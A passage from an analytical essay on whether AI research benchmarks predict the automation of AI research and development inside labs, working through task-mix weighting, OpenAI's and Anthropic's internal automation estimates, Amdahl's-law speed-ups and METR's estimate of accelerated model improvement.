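| Build: research code | 37% of the OpenAI agent tokens with a published breakdown | MLE-bench, PaperBench, PostTrainBench, Φ-Bench | Partial |
| Run: monitoring and debugging | 25% of the same tokens | GF-Bench, OpenAI's private set of 41 bugs | Slight for GF-Bench, close? for OpenAI's |
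| Run: cluster operations | Llama 3 had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days | *SREGym*, *DDBench*, *DistDebug-Bench* | Slight |
| Run: serving | Most of the GPUs in Beam's RL run were serving the model | RSIBench-Infra, *InferenceBench*, *ServerBench* | Partial for speed, slight? for reliability |
| Analyze | Evaluation and analysis had especially many entries in GPT-4's credits | CORE-Bench, *AAAR-1.0* | Slight? |
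| Communicate | The median Anthropic employee's meeting time rose 20% in a year | MLR-Bench, through writing papers | Slight |

The rating for "Decide" is uncertain because agents make small decisions in almost every benchmark. In RSIGym, an agent has to choose which experiments are worth running. This provides some evidence of judgement, but it is very different from dividing thousands of GPUs between competing teams. OpenAI's 41 bugs come from its own experiments, so they are probably the closest match in the table, but outsiders can't inspect them. The serving benchmarks mostly reward speed, and it is less clear how well they test whether an agent can keep a service available for weeks while machines fail.

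Benchmarks' failure to cover communication may matter less than it appears to. Epoch AI suggests that AI systems doing research might not need to write memos summarising their findings if they have other ways to share information. They would still need to settle disagreements about priorities, unless one system made all the decisions.

### How the mix of tasks biases a score

Even if a benchmark samples every kind of work, it can give a misleading total by including them in the wrong proportions. Let *b* be the share of the benchmark that a kind of work makes up, *w* its share of the lab's work, and *s* the AI's success rate at it. Adding up over all kinds of work gives

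benchmark score = Σ *b* × *s*

work-weighted score = Σ *w* × *s*

gap = Σ (*b* − *w*) × *s*

Here is an invented example with two kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Share of benchmark (*b*) | Share of lab work (*w*) | Success rate (*s*) | *b* × *s* | *w* × *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code tasks | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Everything else | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | 0.70 | 0.45 |

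The benchmark score is 0.70, but the AI would succeed at only 45% of the lab's work. The gap is

(0.8 − 0.3) × 0.8 + (0.2 − 0.7) × 0.3 = 0.25

If the AI were equally good at both kinds of work, there would be no gap, however unrepresentative the benchmark was.

The work-weighted score depends on the unit used for *w*. In the hypothetical researcher's week, writing code took 25% of staff time but 60% of agent tokens. With the success rates above, the score would be 0.43 by staff time and 0.60 by tokens. The benchmark's shares also depend on the unit. Counting tasks gives Φ-Bench, which has 85 tasks, about 14 times the weight of Singularity-Bench, which has six much larger ones.

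An unrepresentative benchmark can also make AI look worse than it is. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates for August to mid-October. Without human help, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing code for inference and serving. At those rates, agents would score 36% on a benchmark with 80% serving tasks and 20% monitoring tasks. If a lab's work were split equally between the two, the work-weighted score would be 52%. OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate, so the two rates may partly reflect how hard the assigned tasks were. Still, agents did better at monitoring, which has few public benchmarks, than at serving, which has many, so a lack of benchmarks for some kind of work is poor evidence that AI is bad at it.

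Changing the weights in a score can't correct for a kind of work that has no test, because the success rate on that work is unknown. Suppose code makes up 30% of the work, with a success rate of 0.8, other tested work makes up 30%, with a rate of 0.3, and the remaining 40% has no test. The tested work contributes 0.33 to the score and the untested work could contribute anywhere from 0 to 0.4, so the true score could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.73.

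### Differences within one kind of work

Changing the weights also assumes that an AI would succeed as often at a lab's data tasks, for example, as at a benchmark's. But these tasks can differ greatly in size. In the main experiment in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, agents chose 10,000 training examples from a pool of 665,000 and had ten rounds to improve their choice. Olmo 3's developers started with about 380,000 times as many web documents as there were examples in that pool, and they couldn't have afforded to train the full model ten times.

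Cluster work also changes with size. In the version of GF-Bench without examples, each prompt with full logs for two GPUs was about 13,800 tokens long. If logs grew in proportion, Llama 3's 16,384 GPUs would produce about 113 million tokens for one check, and someone would have to decide which parts the model should read. Benchmark jobs are also so small that a hardware fault would interrupt only one in hundreds.

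Most of Φ-Bench's tasks involve a single GPU program, whereas Epoch AI describes researchers dealing with a million lines of code. An agent can write a fast function that passes every test in its container but breaks another team's experiments, because the agent may not know that they depend on the old function.

Feedback is often slower in a lab than in a benchmark. An agent with a 10-hour limit can run 20 half-hour experiments one after another and waste several. A team whose experiments take two days each can run only three in a week, so it has to choose them more carefully. Some problems also take a long time to appear. The bug in SmolLM3's training software became noticeable only after two days and a trillion tokens.

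A benchmark also has to define success in advance. *ServerBench* does this more realistically than most, by combining speed, revenue and cost, but somebody still had to choose the formula. The Olmo 3 team had no such formula for weighing mathematics against other abilities.

Mistakes can do far more damage in a lab than in a benchmark, which changes how accurate an agent needs to be. In GF-Bench's test data, 60 of the 110 jobs were faulty. Llama 3's training run had an unexpected interruption every 3.1 hours on average, so a monitor that checked it every ten minutes would get about 18 healthy readings for each failure. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms on the 50 normal jobs, but a model with a false-alarm rate of almost 6% would have a 5% chance of doing the same. At that rate, the monitor would raise about one false alarm for every real failure. If a false alarm led to a ten-minute restart,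 it would waste about 2,700 GPU-hours, but in the benchmark it would count as one wrong answer. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure false alarms at realistic failure rates.

### Why a benchmark need not resemble the job

A benchmark can measure a skill that many kinds of work require, even if its tasks don't resemble that work, just as an eye test measures something drivers need. Wang and colleagues, who criticise the focus on programming, accept that better software skills could speed up other work because people use software for so much of it. For example, an agent that codes well might write a program to monitor a cluster even if it had never practised cluster operations.

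A benchmark can predict performance at work without having the same mix of tasks, as long as its scores have a stable relationship with that performance. Suppose five successive models score 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% on a benchmark and complete 5%, 12%, 19%, 26% and 33% of a lab's tasks. Each 10-point rise in score comes with a 7-point rise in the share of tasks completed, so a model that scores 80% should complete about 40% of the lab's tasks, even though the benchmark is far easier than the work. This prediction could fail if the lab trained its next model on tasks much like the benchmark's, because that might raise the score to 80% with little change in performance at work.

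Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that scores on different benchmarks are highly correlated, even across subjects. One possible explanation is a general ability that improves everything at once. If so, a good coding score is also a sign of progress at work that nobody has tested. Another is that companies collect training data for each subject separately and make sure that every release improves in most of them. In that case, work that companies neither test nor train for could fall behind without affecting any score. The correlations don't show which explanation is right, because most of the benchmarks have clear goals and checkable answers, and much of the untested work has neither.

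Some benchmarks are meant to give early warning of automated AI research, but a test as hard as a lab's entire research programme would show high scores only once AI could already do the research. Epoch AI thinks that a comprehensive set of AI research benchmarks would be a leading indicator of an intelligence explosion. The main obstacles to building one are that outsiders can't see much of the important work and that experiments at a realistic scale are expensive. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that current evidence, including benchmarks, is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and calls for other indicators to be collected more systematically.

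Weighting tasks by their share of the work may also be the wrong way to predict full automation. A lab whose AI could do 95% of its work would still need people if the other 5% included deciding what to train next. Forecasters would learn more from a good test of that decision than from another hundred coding tasks.

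## Do benchmark results carry over to work inside the labs?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published estimates of how much of their own research AI can do. OpenAI measured how often agents succeed at the tasks they receive, and Anthropic measured how much of its work Claude leads.

### Success rates at OpenAI

OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35% over the same months, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

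The kind of work affects AI agents' success more than its length does. Their success rate is 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing inference code. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, presents the lower rate as a weakness in core software engineering.

That weakness is surprising given that GPT-6 Astra sped up 16 of the 20 systems (80%) in RSIBench-Infra by more than 10%. But a lab's own serving code is probably better tuned than the benchmark's starting point, and any change to that code has to work with everything that depends on it. The two results also define success differently, and OpenAI's result covers whichever models its staff were using. Even so, the benchmark's 80% would have been far too high as a forecast for the lab.

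The 79% for monitoring, which few public benchmarks test, is a reason not to assume that untested work is harder for AI, but it could hide a serious weakness. Many runs need no attention for hours, and an agent that watches one overnight and correctly reports that nothing happened has presumably done its job. In an invented example, a run stays healthy on 80% of nights, and the agent succeeds on 95% of those nights but only 15% of the others. Its success rate is

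0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 79%

although it mishandles most of the faults. A lab would need separate figures for healthy and failing runs before it could leave an agent in charge of an expensive one.

### Who chose the tasks and who judged them

OpenAI's mix of delegated tasks changed between March and October, so better choices about what to delegate may explain part of the improvement. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones in both months. If 10% of the tasks were easy in March and 65% in October, the overall success rate would rise from 24% to 46% without any change in the agents.

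The mix of tasks could also have shifted toward harder ones. OpenAI found that researchers delegated more high-level and longer tasks as the year went on, which would make the agents' improvement look smaller than it was. Comparing tasks of similar length removes only part of this problem, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. A benchmark avoids the problem by giving every model the same tasks.

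In its September analysis, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify each task as a success or failure and to estimate how long a person would have taken. The published success rates left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. For example, if 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 47 clearly failed and 13 were uncertain, the published rate would be 40 ÷ 87, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 53%. Research with unclear goals is especially likely to be classified as uncertain, so the published rate may mostly describe the work that is easiest to check.

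Epoch AI also used models as judges to estimate the human effort behind 7,524 code changes to OpenAI's Codex. Three models from different companies each estimated the hours, and Epoch AI took the middle estimate. This protects against one model's odd answer but not against a mistake that all three make. For example, Epoch AI gave each model one change at a time, so none could detect code that had come from elsewhere.

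This measure also counts a completed task as a success even if it contributes nothing to research, such as a correctly run experiment on a bad idea. By October, OpenAI's agents were working an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out about an earlier figure, such figures measure how much work OpenAI hands over, not how many people agents could replace.

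### How much of Anthropic's work Claude leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. At level 0, AI plays no part, and the middle levels cover assistance and collaboration. At level 4, Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it works without human involvement.

In August 2026 Claude led 26% of the measured AI research and development work inside Anthropic, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or higher, but none had reached level 5, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. When leading, Claude might, for example, diagnose, repair and test a broken data pipeline, then ask an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

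The index weights tasks by human working time, so its 26% is closer to a share of staff time than a simple count of tasks would be. The 26% isn't comparable with OpenAI's 46%, which is a success rate and leaves out tasks that staff never delegate.

The rise from under 1% probably exaggerates how suddenly Claude's contribution grew, because a task counts as led by Claude only when Claude does most of it. For example, if a quarter of the work consisted of tasks where Claude did 45% in February and 55% in August, the share of work it led would rise by 25 percentage points, but the share of total work it did would rise by only 2.5 points.

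Claude also did much of the rating. It investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader then assigned a level. Separating these jobs stops the investigator from grading its own findings, but both may make the same mistake about how much people contributed. Agreement between two Claude graders would therefore be good evidence that they apply the scale consistently, but only weak evidence that the levels are correct. A better check would be to have the people who did the work rate a random sample of it.

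Epoch AI has rated its own list of more than sixty tasks on this scale. Those ratings are judgements of how far current AI automates each task in general, while Anthropic's describe practice at one company. A task could score high on Epoch AI's list and low at Anthropic if staff there don't trust an agent with it.

Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extends Anthropic's trend and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and may come close to full automation by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the first 26%. Labs usually start by handing over the tasks agents do best, so the last tasks could take much longer.

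### Why partial automation gives limited speed

Suppose AI makes a share *p* of a lab's work *k* times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before. Work that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *k*, so

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *k*)

If 30% of the work becomes 10 times as fast, the whole becomes

1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.03) = 1.37 times as fast

Even if AI did that 30% instantly, the work as a whole would be only 1.43 times as fast, because the other 70% would take as long as before (Amdahl's law).

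| Share of the work affected | That share is twice as fast | 10 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10 |

Doubling the speed of 90% of the work has the same effect as making half of the work 10 times as fast. Modest help with almost everything can therefore matter more than near-complete automation of a few tasks. Suppose the 26% of work that Claude leads at Anthropic became 10 times as fast, another 64% became 1.5 times as fast and the last 10% didn't change. The work as a whole would be 1.81 times as fast, compared with 1.31 times if only the work Claude leads sped up.

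As Claude produced more code at Anthropic, human code review became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Checking can take effort in mathematics too. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a set of AI-generated mathematical results on October 6, then withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

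The formula gives too high a speed-up when agents create new checking work. If reviewing their output added 5% to the original workload, the speed-up in the first example would fall from 1.37 to 1.28. The result is also too high when someone uses shares of staff time to predict how long a project will take. If a project spends half its duration waiting for training runs, making 30% of the staff's work 10 times as fast affects only 15% of the duration, so the project becomes 1.16 times as fast.

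The formula underestimates the speedup when people reorganise their work. Suppose a project takes 30 hours of coding and 70 hours of planning, much of it to avoid coding the wrong experiment. When coding takes only 3 hours, the team can try several rough versions and plan less. If planning fell to 40 hours, the project would take 43 hours instead of 100, a 2.3-fold speedup.

An eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output is evidence that such reorganisation happens. If coding had taken half of everyone's time and each piece of code had needed a fixed amount of other work, output could at most have doubled, however fast coding became. Staff must therefore have produced more code for each hour of other work. Kwa, of METR, argues that the overall gain for Anthropic's researchers is plausibly more than twofold, though some colleagues disagree. The argument depends on how much the additional code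 is worth.

### What people report and what experiments find

Researchers' estimates of the benefit are often large. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Taken literally, this means six people with agents are worth at least as much as ten without, a gain of about two-thirds per person. But the question was hypothetical, and few respondents can have tested such a trade.

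In interviews, OpenAI's researchers also complained about agents' poor research judgement and "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra but said that Codex had helped generate key pre-training insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. The examples are few, but they are evidence that agents have begun to contribute ideas, something that benchmarks with a fixed goal seldom test.

People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In an early-2025 study by METR, people overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent on tasks by an average of 40 percentage points, enough to make a 20% slowdown feel like a 20% saving. METR (2026) mentions this result in a later survey of AI users. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in that survey, perhaps because knowing about the earlier study made them more cautious.

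METR's second productivity study systematically missed the tasks where developers expected the largest gains from AI, because they had come to expect so much help from it. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have affected who took part. METR (2026) concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on the benefit to these developers. The most active AI users, whose experience is most relevant to a frontier lab, were among those most likely to be missing from the study.

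Labs have also used staff surveys in their safety arguments. In May 2026 METR reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The reviewers thought the staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and question framing. They also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation.

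Reports of higher productivity can also include work of little value. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain with Claude Mythos, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that some of this gain may come from tasks nobody would otherwise have done. According to the essay, better measurement could establish the true gain, which matters because a real fourfold gain would justify expecting powerful AI much sooner.

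### Are the labs improving their models faster?

Measuring how fast the models themselves improve avoids some of these problems. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

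The estimate depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. The all-developer figure may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

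METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, but it thinks other causes unrelated to AI mattered in late 2025. The 80% is a judgement based on interviews and internal data, much of which Anthropic redacted, and not the result of a controlled experiment. If the estimate is right, AI raised the pace of progress from 1 to about 1.7, and other causes added the remaining 0.2.

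That is more than some experts expected. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

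The 1.9 figure is itself based on benchmarks, so it can't show whether benchmark results carry over to other work. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Much of the evidence therefore concerns tasks with clear answers, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out. A lab could be improving its models on such tasks twice as fast while making slower progress on judgement or long projects.

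### Do benchmarks predict automation?

METR (2026) explains why benchmark scores tend to overestimate performance in real work. Labs can also use tasks that software can grade as RL environments, and they train their models extensively on such tasks. To avoid this overestimate, METR notes, a benchmark designer would need to make more realistic environments than the labs can.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* is similarly cautious about benchmark scores. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* goes further, saying that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development and that evidence from inside the companies is necessary. Relying on that evidence makes the public more dependent on what companies choose to disclose.

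High scores may still give early warning of automation. On CORE-Bench, the easier test of reproducing papers, AI systems went from about 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. Yet in February 2026 Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's measured work, so using the benchmark to measure automation would have greatly overstated how much research AI was leading. Claude's share reached 26% by August, and anyone who had dismissed the benchmark would have been unprepared for the increase.
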